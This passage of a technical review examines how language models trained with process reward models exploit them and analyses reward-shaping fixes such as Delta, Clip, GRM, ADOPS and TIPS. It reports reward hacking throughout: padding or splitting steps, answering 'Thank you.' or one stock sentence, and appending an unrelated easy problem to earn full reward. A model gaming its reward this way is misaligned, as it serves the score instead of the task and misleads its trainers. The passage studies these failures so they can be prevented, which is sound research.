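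Models can also increase the sum of step rewards by repeating steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* warns that they often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Its example reward has the PRM flag circular reasoning and deducts 0.3 if the final answer is not exactly right. The paper does not report how often models do this or how well the penalty works.

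The min-form rule values a solution by its worst step. In the example this is step 7, with a score of −0.70. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its credit, and later steps get zero. The method, called PURE, approximates this by multiplying each score by a weight before summing:

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

where rᵢ is the score of step i. The lower the temperature T, the more weight goes to the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in the main runs, step 7 has 82% of the weight and step 5 has 15%. Adding another high-scoring step no longer raises the total much, and planning steps lose credit when the calculation fails.

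With this rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. Runs that used PRM scores needed only about 30% as many updates to reach a given accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark as runs that used checked answers alone. The table shows the average accuracy across five benchmarks for the best saved version of each model.

| Model | Before training | PRM scores only | Checked answers only | PRM scores plus checked answers for 10% |
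|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3 for PRM scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five benchmark results average 48.3, the same as for checked answers alone. The combined reward's average of 53.3 depends heavily on AMC23, a small test on which it scored 82.5% and each reward alone scored 60%. Without AMC23, its lead shrinks from 5 points to about 0.6. On the other two models, the combined reward leads by 2 to 3 points with or without AMC23.

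The Qwen2.5-7B figures also probably contain a copying error. The same five scores appear for PRM rewards alone and for the combined reward in a comparison of temperatures.

Selective credit can have the same effect as summing. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM that writes out a check of each step, labels the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the solution. To produce the training labels without reference answers, a larger model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. The paper then used the PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward formulas.

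Selective Advantage first gives every step positive credit if the solution is accepted and negative credit if it is rejected. It then sets the credit to zero for steps labelled correct in rejected solutions and steps labelled incorrect in accepted ones. This is meant to avoid punishing good steps, but a step labelled correct can then never receive negative credit.

Suppose the PRM accepts half of all solutions, and each step gets a credit of +1 in an accepted solution and −1 in a rejected one. A line of filler that appears equally often in both should average zero. Under Selective Advantage it averages +0.5, because the method removes the filler's −1 credits. A real calculation that the PRM marks wrong in 20% of solutions, all of them rejected, averages only +0.3. Training therefore favours filler over calculation. The bicycle reward had the same fault, since it didn't penalize moving away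 from the goal.

The number of steps did grow throughout the run. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the PRM performing poorly on long solutions, where it flags few steps. Both explanations may be right. Selective Advantage still had the highest accuracy (44.0%) of the four formulas they compared, presumably in runs that penalized extra steps.

### Dividing by the number of steps

Averaging the scores might seem to remove the reward for length. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward of

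0.4·k/n + 0.6·y,

where k of the n steps are correct according to the PRM and y is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if not. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps. In their example, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps after 80 training iterations and needed 39 steps for the same problem after 270. It got the same answer both times. This formula had the lowest accuracy of the four.

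Splitting works because extra correct steps dilute the wrong ones. With two wrong steps out of 20, the first term is 0.36, and with two out of 40 it is 0.38. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), magnifies this small difference because it subtracts the average reward of a group of solutions and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the PRM rejects every solution to a hard problem, each solution has two wrong steps, and half of them have 20 steps and half have 40. The short ones then have an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1. In a group where half the solutions are accepted and the step scores are all alike, the rejected solutions also get −1 and the accepted ones +1.

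Global Step-Reward, a formula from earlier work, had the opposite effect. It gives each step of an n-step solution 1/n if the step is correct and −1/n if it is not. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the model put its entire solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to one correct step earning 1, while each correct step of a longer solution earns only a fraction. But n correct steps also add up to 1, so the division alone does not favour merging steps.

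The code favours merging because it subtracts the average step reward from every step. Suppose most solutions have ten steps, nine of them correct, so the average step reward is 0.08. Before the code divides by the spread, a solution with ten correct steps earns 1 − 10 × 0.08 = 0.2 in total, while the same solution written as one correct step earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Merging can also hide errors, since the PRM usually judged the first part of the merged step to be correct and the model received positive credit for the whole step.

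Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions from each step. If two solutions both earn a total of 0.6 and the average step reward is 0.1, the three-step solution ends with 0.3 and the twelve-step one with −0.6. Their code treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped writing blank lines. One answer without them gives the median of an isosceles triangle as √545, about 23.3, when the correct length is 30. They fixed the problem by subtracting one number from each token's return-to-go, instead of one number for every remaining step.

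### A scorer that does not know where the text ends

PURE's minimum rule delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. With PRM scores alone, the reward kept rising after about update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Every run that relied only on PRM scores eventually failed in this way.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the error to the PRM's architecture. The PRM processes text from left to right and scores each step using only the problem and the text so far, so the score can't reflect whether anything follows. A polite remark before a solution is harmless, and the PRM gives it a high score even when it is the entire answer.

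The minimum rule makes this worse. It removes the incentive to pad, but it encourages the model to write as little as possible, because an additional step can lower the minimum and can never raise it. In the nine-step example, the minimum falls from 0.75 after step 4 to −0.70 by the end, so the model would have scored higher by stopping after step 4.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw this happen much faster. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The only reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM trained to find the first error. Within 100 training steps, the reward was 1.0 and accuracy was 0%. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This resembles the "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" failure, but here the model did not attempt a solution.

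Cheng and colleagues suggest PRMs that generate text as a possible remedy. ScalePRM uses one, which reads the complete solution before giving its verdict. Early runs rewarded the language model for the verdict alone, with no format rules, and the model learned to append a second problem that it could already solve.

In one example, the problem asks how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The language model answers 2.5, which is a walking speed, then correctly multiplies an unrelated matrix by −1/2. It received a reward of 1.0, although the correct answer was 204. Training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. A simpler reward model that gave only a verdict, without checking steps, worked until about step 400 and then failed suddenly, so several hundred stable steps are weak evidence that a learned reward is safe.

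Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving zero reward unless the solution had exactly one marked answer and no text after it. With this rule, training on the PRM's verdict reached an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers. A learned verdict can therefore be a useful reward, at least for the length of that run. The verdict also reflected knowledge that the checked answers did not supply, since the PRM had 14 billion parameters and learned from the judgements of a 32-billion-parameter model.

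Many PRMs' scores also depend surprisingly little on the problem being solved. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question and left only the solution, the average score fell by 0.07 for the Qwen PRM and 0.20 for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM. Some of these solutions probably already had low scores that could not fall far, so the averages understate how much the PRMs use the question.

### Text that the scorer has not seen

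A PRM learns from solutions written by particular models, but reinforcement learning changes the solutions the policy writes. Liu and colleagues report that many learned reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. They also find that outcome rewards can work better than PRMs in reinforcement learning, even where PRMs are better at choosing among finished solutions.

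Tiwari and colleagues repeated their training run with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see how much of the gain came from style, they had GPT-4o reword the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from the following year's competition, the average score was 0.246 for the original model, 0.641 for the trained model and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

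The remaining 57% persisted after rewording, but accuracy barely changed, so it is not evidence of better reasoning. The experiment also has no comparison run with checked answers. AIME problems are so hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that training on correct answers might also have improved it very little. The results show that the reward can rise without a comparable gain in accuracy, but not that a better reward would have taught this model to solve the problems.

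Checking answers does not prevent every failure of this kind. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PURE's combined reward, but doubled the PRM's part. Until update 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and this did no visible harm. At update 361, long and highly repetitive answers began to appear among those the checker accepted. Rewards and accuracy collapsed at update 365.

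They conclude that the accepted repetitive answers caused the collapse, since each one reinforced repetition. The answer checker checked only the final result, and the PRM's training data contained no such repetition. The timing fits this explanation, but it comes from one run. When they gave these answers a reward of 0 instead of 1, training still collapsed. They found that the model had switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their detector missed. That would explain why the fix failed, but it also means they never tested a run without rewarded repetition.

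The clearest check on PURE is a rerun by Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, which used PURE's code, minimum rule and settings with two new PRMs. Both were built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained on the solutions in PRM800K. One learned from the human labels, while the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct itself assigned to each step being right or wrong.

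With the human-labelled PRM as the only reward, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model lasted several hundred. With the unlabelled PRM, both models finished training without signs of exploitation. Their average accuracy on three benchmarks was 54.3% and 47.3%, compared with 52.6% and 43.2% when the reward came from checking answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs failed before training ended.

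This confirms that models exploit PRMs even under the minimum rule, but it qualifies two of PURE's findings. The delay until update 270 depends on the PRM, since another PRM trained on the same human labels failed much sooner. Exploitation is also not inevitable within a run of this length, although PURE concluded that it was.

Adding checked answers for 10% of problems was also less reliable in the rerun. On Qwen2.5-7B, at least one run with each PRM still failed before the end. The human-labelled PRM has no result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with or without checked answers, because exploitation began too quickly. Gadetsky and colleagues do not know why the unlabelled PRM was more robust. It averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, well below PURE's own PRM, so accuracy at finding errors poorly predicts how a PRM will behave in training.

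### Which failures a potential would prevent

The table shows whether the incentive behind each failure would have disappeared if these runs had used the same scores as a potential, with γ = 1 and a potential of zero for every finished or cut-off text.

| Failure | Would the incentive disappear? | Outcome reward in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Planning without solving | Yes | None, or checked answers for 10% of problems |
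| Splitting steps to dilute errors | Yes | The PRM's verdict |
| Filler under Selective Advantage | Yes, if shaping replaces the rule that cancels credits | The PRM's verdict |
| Merging everything into one step | Only if the code stops subtracting an average from every step | The PRM's verdict in ScalePRM; PURE's varied |
| Empty or meaningless answers | Yes | None |
| High-scoring style with wrong answers | Yes | None |
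| Appending an easier problem | No | The PRM's verdict |
| Repetition that the answer checker accepts | No | Checked answers for 10% of problems |

If the potential Φ is set to zero when the text ends, the model loses whatever it gained from the scores along the way. A seven-step plan, an empty reply and a full but wrong solution would all earn −Φ(s₀) in total, where s₀ is the bare problem.

Subtracting an average from every step's reward would undo the incentive to merge steps. As in the four-step solution, the model would earn reward for each extra step, so training would favor padded solutions.

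The last two failures in the table would remain because they come from errors in the outcome reward, which shaping does not correct. In one, the learned verdict accepts an unrelated matrix calculation, and in the other, the answer checker gives a repetitive correct answer the same reward as a concise one.

Many of these runs had no outcome reward. In those runs, a zero terminal potential would remove the incentive to learn as well as the incentive to exploit. Every solution to a problem would have the same total reward, so the average policy-gradient update from the reward would be zero. PURE also penalises drift from the starting model, so with equal rewards the best policy would be the starting model itself. In the version with checked answers for 10% of problems, the model would learn from only about 800 problems, and the other 7,200 would add noise.

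The models in the PRM-only runs improved before they failed, and in one case there was no visible failure. Under the minimum rule, this improvement came from the terminal potential. If the potential of each partial solution is its lowest score so far, starting from the highest possible score, the changes in potential add up to the finished solution's lowest score minus a constant. This is the reward that PURE approximates. Since the constant is the same for every solution, rewards differ only because the finished solutions have different potentials. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 39.5% to 48.3%, but later in training the model was also rewarded for answering "Thank you."

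## Can an existing process reward model be converted so that it preserves the best policy?

An existing process reward model (PRM) can be converted so that it preserves the best policy if the training code subtracts every score it adds, and if the amount left to subtract when the model chooses a step depends only on earlier steps. Ordinary shaping with the PRM's score as the potential meets both conditions. Delta, an early conversion for language models, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score instead of the previous one, so the credit for each step depends on its own score. A conversion from 2026 subtracts the solution's average score from every step's score. Its extra rewards always sum to zero, but it can still favour a wrong answer when the algorithm credits each step with its return-to-go.

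### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. A correct answer received a reward of 5. When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they also rewarded each step with its score from a process reward model, between 0 and 1, accuracy had fallen to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training problems.

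The model had learned to write many short steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote headings such as "Establish formula", which scored 0.96, and later steps of just one word or an emoji. The emoji scored 0.20, and the solution's total reward was 146. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly reports that training directly on aggregated PRM rewards raised the PRM's scores while the answer checker's scores stayed flat.

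Normalising the scores only delayed the problem. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after the second pass to 12.4% after the fifth. Gao and colleagues also tested a length penalty and division by the number of steps, using artificial solutions instead of training runs. They took a correct solution and added nonsense steps to the end, repeated a middle step, or repeated the last sentence. Under the length penalty, the versions with nonsense or repeated steps still had a higher total than the original. With enough copies of the last sentence, the repetitive version scored higher under both remedies.

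They then proposed two conversions. Clip replaces the score rₖ of step k with

min(rₖ − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. With η = 0.5, the heading that scored 0.96 would earn nothing and the emoji would cost 0.3. Adding steps can no longer increase the total. But Clip does not preserve the best policy in general, because two correct solutions get different totals if one contains more low-scoring steps. A correct answer worth 5 would have to contain more than ten steps scored at zero before an unpenalised wrong answer beat it, so the main effect is a preference for solutions with few doubtful steps.

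Delta pays the difference between neighbouring scores. In a solution of K steps, step k earns

rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, rₖ for k = K − 1, and 0 for k = K.

The last step gets no PRM reward because the answer check already covers it. Gao and colleagues also combined the two by clipping the scores and then taking differences. The table shows accuracy on MATH, first when the model always picks its most likely next token and then when it samples at random.

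| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both conversions prevented the collapse, but the gains over checked answers alone were small. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination improved accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for the most likely answer and 1.2 points for sampled answers. On one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy for the most likely answer fell by 0.4 points. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so the smaller differences could be noise. The sampled results are more convincing because all six models improved.

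### Delta subtracts the wrong neighbour

Delta's rewards telescope. In a complete solution, all the scores cancel except the first, so the total is r₁ plus the outcome reward. Gao and colleagues emphasise that this total has an upper limit, however many steps the model writes. But a bounded total is a weaker property than policy invariance, and a theorem in their own appendix shows why Delta lacks the latter. If α is the weight on the PRM rewards, the return-to-go of every step before the last is

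αrₖ + outcome reward.

The model chooses step k, and rₖ is the score of that step, so the extra term favours steps that the PRM scores highly. With potential-based shaping, the extra term would be −α times the score before the step, which the model can no longer change.

Delta uses an action-dependent potential equal to minus the score of the chosen step. Shaping therefore raises each step's Q-value by its score, and Delta lacks the correction that would remove the resulting preference for high-scoring steps.

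The weights in these runs limited the damage. PRM scores lie between 0 and 1 and a correct answer earned 5, so a higher score could make up for a chance of success at most 20 percentage points lower.

This credit is closer to the effective reward of Setlur and colleagues than to the potential-based shaping of 1999. The PRM's training labels were 1 if any of eight completions reached the right answer, so its score estimates the success rate of a best-of-8 prover. Delta therefore credits a step with the model's chance of success plus 0.2 times the prover's. Except at the last step, this differs from the effective reward only by a baseline. Setlur and colleagues saw most of their gains with weights between 0.5 and 6, so Delta's lower weight of 0.2 may partly explain why its gains were small.

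The missing score for the last step creates an incentive to delay the answer. Suppose the model can finish now with an answer that is certain to be correct. Finishing gives a return-to-go of 5. Writing a line of filler that scores 0.9, then giving the same answer, gives 5.9. The model faces the same choice again after the filler, so postponing the answer increases its return-to-go as long as the delay lowers accuracy by less than 18 percentage points. The tests with artificial solutions could not reveal this because they compared the totals for whole solutions, which include only the first step's score.

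Clipping the scores before applying Delta removes this incentive, because clipped scores are never positive and a line of filler therefore cannot earn more than finishing. This may be one reason the combination had the highest accuracy for the most likely answer, although its lead over Delta alone was under one point.

### Paying the scores back

A more general approach came from research on intrinsic motivation, which gives agents extra rewards for things like visiting new places. These rewards can distract an agent from its task. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing things it cannot predict may stay in front of a screen that shows random images. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to convert these rewards so that they preserve the best policy, and a longer paper generalised the method.

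The first method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays every bonus as usual until the last step and then subtracts the total. If Fₙ is the bonus at step n, counting from 0, and the episode has N steps, the last step earns

−Σ γⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺFₙ, summed over n = 0, …, N − 2.

The discounted bonuses then sum to zero in every episode. In the fraction problem, the correct solution earned bonuses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so its last step would lose 2.0. The padded wrong solution would lose all 3.95 it had earned.

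Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) prove in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that PBIM preserves the best policy in tasks that end, provided each bonus is future-agnostic, meaning that it depends only on what the agent has done so far. A PRM that reads only the text up to the current step satisfies this condition. The PRM of Rahman and colleagues does not, because it reads the complete solution before it labels the steps, so a later line can change an earlier step's label. The min-form credit of Cheng and colleagues doesn't satisfy it either, because the weight on each score depends on all the others, including later ones.

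With discounting, the deduction that cancels an earlier bonus must grow with the delay between them. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. Language-model training often uses γ = 1, which avoids this problem.

PBIM also makes the end of an episode look bad early in training, because the large deduction always comes at the last step. A second version therefore subtracts a running average of past bonuses from every earlier step, then cancels the remaining total at the last step. This cancellation prevents the subtraction from favouring longer or shorter episodes.

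Generalized reward matching (GRM) allows other repayment schedules. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the code takes back at step t, so the adjusted reward is

Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗFᵢ·m(t, i), summed over i = 0, …, t.

The shares of each bonus that the code subtracts must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the code may not subtract any of a bonus before adding it. At γ = 1, the return-to-go at any step is then the outcome reward minus the part of earlier bonuses not yet subtracted, which the current choice cannot affect.

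If the code subtracts each PRM score one step after adding it, GRM becomes ordinary potential-based shaping, where the potential is the latest score and drops to zero at the end. The table compares the schedules on the fraction problem and includes Delta for contrast. All weights are 1, the potential is zero before any solution steps, and the incorrect step 3 has the inflated score of 0.95.

| Method | Step rewards for the right answer | Return-to-go of the correct step 3 | Return-to-go of the slip | Difference |
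|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take back at once | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take back one step later | +0.5, +0.1, +0.3, −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Take back at the end (PBIM) | +0.5, +0.6, +0.9, −2.0 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 1 |
| Delta | −0.1, −0.3, +0.9, 0 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The three GRM schedules all preserve the difference of 1 between a right and a wrong answer, but they are not equally useful for learning. In policy-gradient training, the balance of shaping reward that has been added but not yet subtracted acts as a baseline. In the earlier calculation for step 3, a potential of 0.6 reduced the number of samples needed from 100 to 52. PBIM's balance at the same point is 1.1, which would raise the number to about 230. This balance grows with every step, so the noise gets worse in long solutions unless a critic removes it.

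Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM and several GRM schedules in two small grid worlds, one with a key and a locked door and the other with a cliff. The conversions kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up learning. Some GRM schedules did better than both PBIM and the unconverted bonus.

### Subtracting the average of the whole solution

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, a three-page extended abstract, adapt GRM to language models. They set γ = 1 and subtract the average PRM reward of the solution from every step:

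Fₜ − F̄, where F̄ is the average over all steps of the solution.

This is easy to compute, and the adjusted rewards sum to zero whatever the model writes. But it drops one of GRM's conditions, because each step's reward is now reduced by an equal share of every score, including scores from steps the model has not yet written. Forbes and colleagues state that the best policy is still preserved, though the abstract does not include the proof.

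The conversion preserves the best policy when whole solutions are compared, because each solution's total reward equals its outcome reward. Many algorithms, however, credit a step only with its return-to-go, and leave out earlier rewards because a choice normally cannot change them. In this case a new step does change earlier rewards, because it changes the average that the code subtracts from the steps before it.

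Suppose the PRM labels each step +1 or −1, and the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer. The model has written four steps, labelled +1, +1, −1 and −1. The table compares three ways to continue.

| Continuation | Average label | Adjusted rewards of the first four steps | Adjusted rewards from step 5 | Total with outcome | Return-to-go of step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good step, right answer | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
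| Six good steps, wrong answer | 0.6 | −2.4 | +2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Six good steps, right answer | 0.6 | −2.4 | +2.4 | 1 | 3.4 |

The totals rank the continuations correctly, but the returns-to-go put the long wrong answer above the short right one. Raising the average makes the first four steps look worse, and the algorithm never charges step 5 for that loss. In general, the return-to-go of step t, counting from 1, is

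outcome reward + (t − 1)·(average of the whole solution − average of the earlier steps).

The first step gets the right credit. At later steps, the model gains by raising the average, and the gain grows with the number of steps already written. In the example, the gain can approach 4, four times the reward for a right answer.

Crediting every step with the total for the whole solution would restore the guarantee, but the PRM would then have no effect. The adjusted scores sum to zero, so every update would be the same as in training on checked answers alone. Subtracting each score one step later instead preserves the best policy with return-to-go credit, and the PRM can still reduce noise or guide an algorithm that looks only a few steps ahead.

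### Correcting scores with the answer check

PBIM and GRM restrict when the code takes rewards back, whereas action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which action is best. As Bahrpeyma describes it, ADOPS estimates value separately for the task reward and the bonuses. If an action's estimated task value is lower than the state's, a correction caps the action's combined value (task plus bonus) just below the state's combined value. Otherwise, the correction keeps the action's combined value from falling below the state's.

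ADOPS works in tasks that never end and allows bonuses to depend on later actions. Its proof assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and in practice the accuracy of its value estimates limits how good its corrections are. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. Bahrpeyma reports that ADOPS kept the benefit of the exploration bonuses there, while earlier conversions did no better than exploration without shaping.

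The language-model version needs no value estimates, because the answer check shows whether the finished solution was right. Let U* be the highest total PRM reward the model has obtained from a state, or zero if that total is negative. For a wrong solution, the correction caps the remaining PRM reward at 1 + U* − ε, where ε is a small positive number. For a right solution, it raises the remaining PRM reward to U* if it is lower.

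The abstract's notation suggests that U* comes from the best policy, so suppose it covers only correct solutions. The table treats each solution as a single step, with ε = 0.01 and U* = 3.

| Solution | PRM reward | With outcome reward | After ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, right | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long, right | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Short, wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded, wrong | 8 | 8 | 3.99 |

The best policy is now to answer correctly, but the padded wrong answer is only 0.01 behind. The size of this gap matters when training penalizes drift from the reference model. At β = 0.5, an outcome reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a right answer against a wrong one by 7.4. A gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a right answer against the padded wrong one by only 1.02, so training would barely favor the right answer. If U* also covers wrong solutions, U* is 8, both right answers rise to 9, and the gap is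 1 again.

Estimating U* is harder for unfinished solutions. A training batch may contain eight solutions to the same problem, but they usually diverge after a few lines, and from then on each state appears in only one solution. Estimating U* would then require extra completions to measure how high a correct solution could score from that state.

### The test on VersaPRM

Forbes and colleagues compared the conversions on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 model-written solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. Each line of reasoning is labeled +1 or −1, and each final answer is marked right or wrong. For each question, they found the solution with the highest total reward from the line labels and the outcome.

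A true positive is a correct solution with the highest total for its question, and a false positive is an incorrect solution with the highest total. A false negative is a correct solution with a lower total, and a true negative is an incorrect solution with a lower total. The table gives each category as a percentage of all solutions.

| Category | Original labels | Delta | GRM or ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
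| True positives | 7.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| False positives | 3.2 | 13.5 | 0 |
| True negatives | 44.6 | 34.2 | 47.8 |
| False negatives | 44.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Much of the 44.8% for the original labels probably comes from correct solutions that have lower totals than other correct solutions with more good lines. There are about 15 solutions per question, so if only one solution per question had the highest total, only 7% of all solutions could be positives. The false positives are better evidence of a dangerous incentive. Of all solutions, 10.6% had the highest total for their question and 3.2% had the highest total but were wrong, so about 30% of the top-scoring solutions were wrong.

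Delta's 13.5% is harder to interpret. If the labels and the outcome have equal weight, a solution's total under Delta is its first line's label, plus 1 if the answer is right. A wrong solution can then reach the highest total only if no right solution to the same question starts with a good line. Almost all right solutions reached the highest total under Delta, so many of the false positives probably come from questions for which the dataset has no right solution. Forbes and colleagues compare each total with the highest positive one. Wrong solutions always total zero under GRM, so these questions would add no false positives, while under Delta a wrong solution with a good first line can add one. This way of counting may therefore explain part of the difference between the two methods.

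The zeros for GRM follow from its definition, since subtracting the average leaves each solution with its outcome reward. The analysis covers only solutions that other models had already written. Forbes and colleagues did not train a language model with any of the conversions, and a full paper with training runs does not appear to have followed. Testing GRM properly would require a training run, because comparing the totals of finished solutions cannot detect errors in the credit for individual steps.

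## What happened when language models were trained with learned potentials?

In published runs, language models trained with rewards that their designers call shaping, or prove leave the best policy unchanged, have usually done better than models trained on outcome rewards alone. Shaping in the sense of the 1999 theorem probably did not cause the gains. Of the four systems below, only one rewards changes in a state potential, and its published scoring code omits the terminal condition. The others reward each step with its own score or add a score to the finished solution, and either method can change which policy is best.

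### Paying for useful searches

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, trained language models to answer factual questions with a search tool. In each turn, the model reasons, writes a query and receives three passages from Wikipedia. After at most four searches it answers, and the outcome reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches an accepted one. The potential of the text so far, S, is

Φ(S) = log Σ p(A | S), summed over the accepted answers A,

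where p(A | S) is the probability that a second model, the teacher, would write A next. The shaping reward for a turn is α times the change in Φ. A search that finds the answer makes the teacher more confident and earns a positive reward, while a misleading search earns a negative one.

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model in training, and the code replaces it with a newer copy every 200 updates. This requires a known answer to each question, but no step labels or separate reward model. Xie and colleagues trained for 500 updates using PPO with γ = 1 and λ = 1. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for Qwen2.5-7B.

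| Test | PPO | PPO with TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 34.5 | 43.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.9 | 43.0 |
| MuSiQue | 8.9 | 17.1 |
| Average of the other four | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| Average of all seven | 37.3 | 41.7 |

The average score was 4.4 points (12%) higher than with PPO. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words rose by 6.2 points (14%). Most of the improvement came from three tests whose questions require the model to combine facts from several articles.

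Part of the gap arose because the baseline, plain PPO, lost accuracy partway through training on the harder questions and only partly recovered. GRPO collapsed after 320 to 350 updates. The results tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, and one table lists 40.9% for what appears to be the same method. Four other models also showed relative gains over PPO, from 7% on Qwen3-4B to 34% on Llama 3.1-8B. The teacher's scoring added about 12% to the computation for each update.

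### The missing last term

TIPS meets several of the theorem's conditions. The plain difference in Φ is the right formula for undiscounted training, a constant α only rescales the potential, and the teacher stays fixed while it scores a batch. It is less clear that TIPS meets the condition on the terminal potential. The proof assumes this potential is zero, on the grounds that subtracting a constant from Φ can always make it so. One constant cannot do this for every episode, because episodes end in different texts with different potentials. The code has to set the last potential in each episode to zero.

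The published pseudocode only subtracts successive potentials and sets none to zero. The accompanying overhead estimate is based on five scored texts, which is consistent with scoring the question and then the text after each of four searches. If the training code works the same way, the final answer has no shaping term.

Suppose α = 0.1 and the teacher, given only the question, would answer correctly 0.25% of the time, so Φ = −6. A useful search raises that probability to about 50%, so Φ = −0.7, while a useless search leaves it unchanged.

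| Search | Shaping for the search | Last term, if the terminal potential is zero | Total with the last term | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +0.53 | +0.07 | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Useless | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0 |

The last term gives both episodes the same extra reward. Without it, the useful search earns 0.53 more, in addition to any benefit for the answer. A model that already knows the answer would then get a higher total by searching first. This changes the best policy, although searching first may be a good habit to teach. Because Φ is a logarithm, the uncancelled shaping reward can also be larger than the outcome reward. If the teacher's initial probability is one in a million and the search makes it nearly certain, the search earns about 1.4, so a wrong answer after this search earns more than a right answer without it.

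If the code does include the last term, the gains need a different explanation from the one Xie and colleagues give, which is that TIPS gives credit to the turns that helped. Their lemma shows that, with λ = 1, shaping changes the return-to-go of every token in a turn by −α times the potential before that turn. The potential is then only a baseline and gives no information about which query was better.

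The experiments do not settle whether the shaping reward acts as a baseline or as a bonus for evidence. All three models improved when the average shaping reward was between 0.05 and 0.3 per turn. Smaller rewards helped little or not at all, and larger ones gave changes between −3.4% and +3.1%. Both explanations fit these results, because a baseline reduces noise only at the right scale, and a bonus for evidence competes with the outcome reward when it is too large.

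The choice of teacher mattered more. When either of two other models replaced the frozen copy as teacher for Qwen2.5-7B, exact matches fell to 30.0% or 29.0%, compared with 37.3% for PPO without shaping. Both were at least as good at the task as Qwen2.5-7B. Xie and colleagues conclude that a teacher should resemble the model in training, because evidence that helps one model may not help another. A poor baseline can also slow learning this much without changing the best policy, whereas a leftover terminal term would add the teacher's preferences directly to the reward.

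They also report a case in which a search returned the correct answer, *Watchmen*, but the teacher became slightly less confident in that answer. The last term would let the model recover the lost reward when it answered, so that it would not be penalised for a good search.

A variant of TIPS rewards only turns that raise the teacher's confidence above its previous maximum, and never penalises a turn. The paper argues that this also preserves the best policy, because the extra return depends only on the maximums before the turn and at the end. But the model's searches affect the final maximum, so the extra return is a bonus for the best evidence found and can change which policy is best. The variant reached 35.2%, below PPO without shaping.

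### A shaping claim that later disappeared

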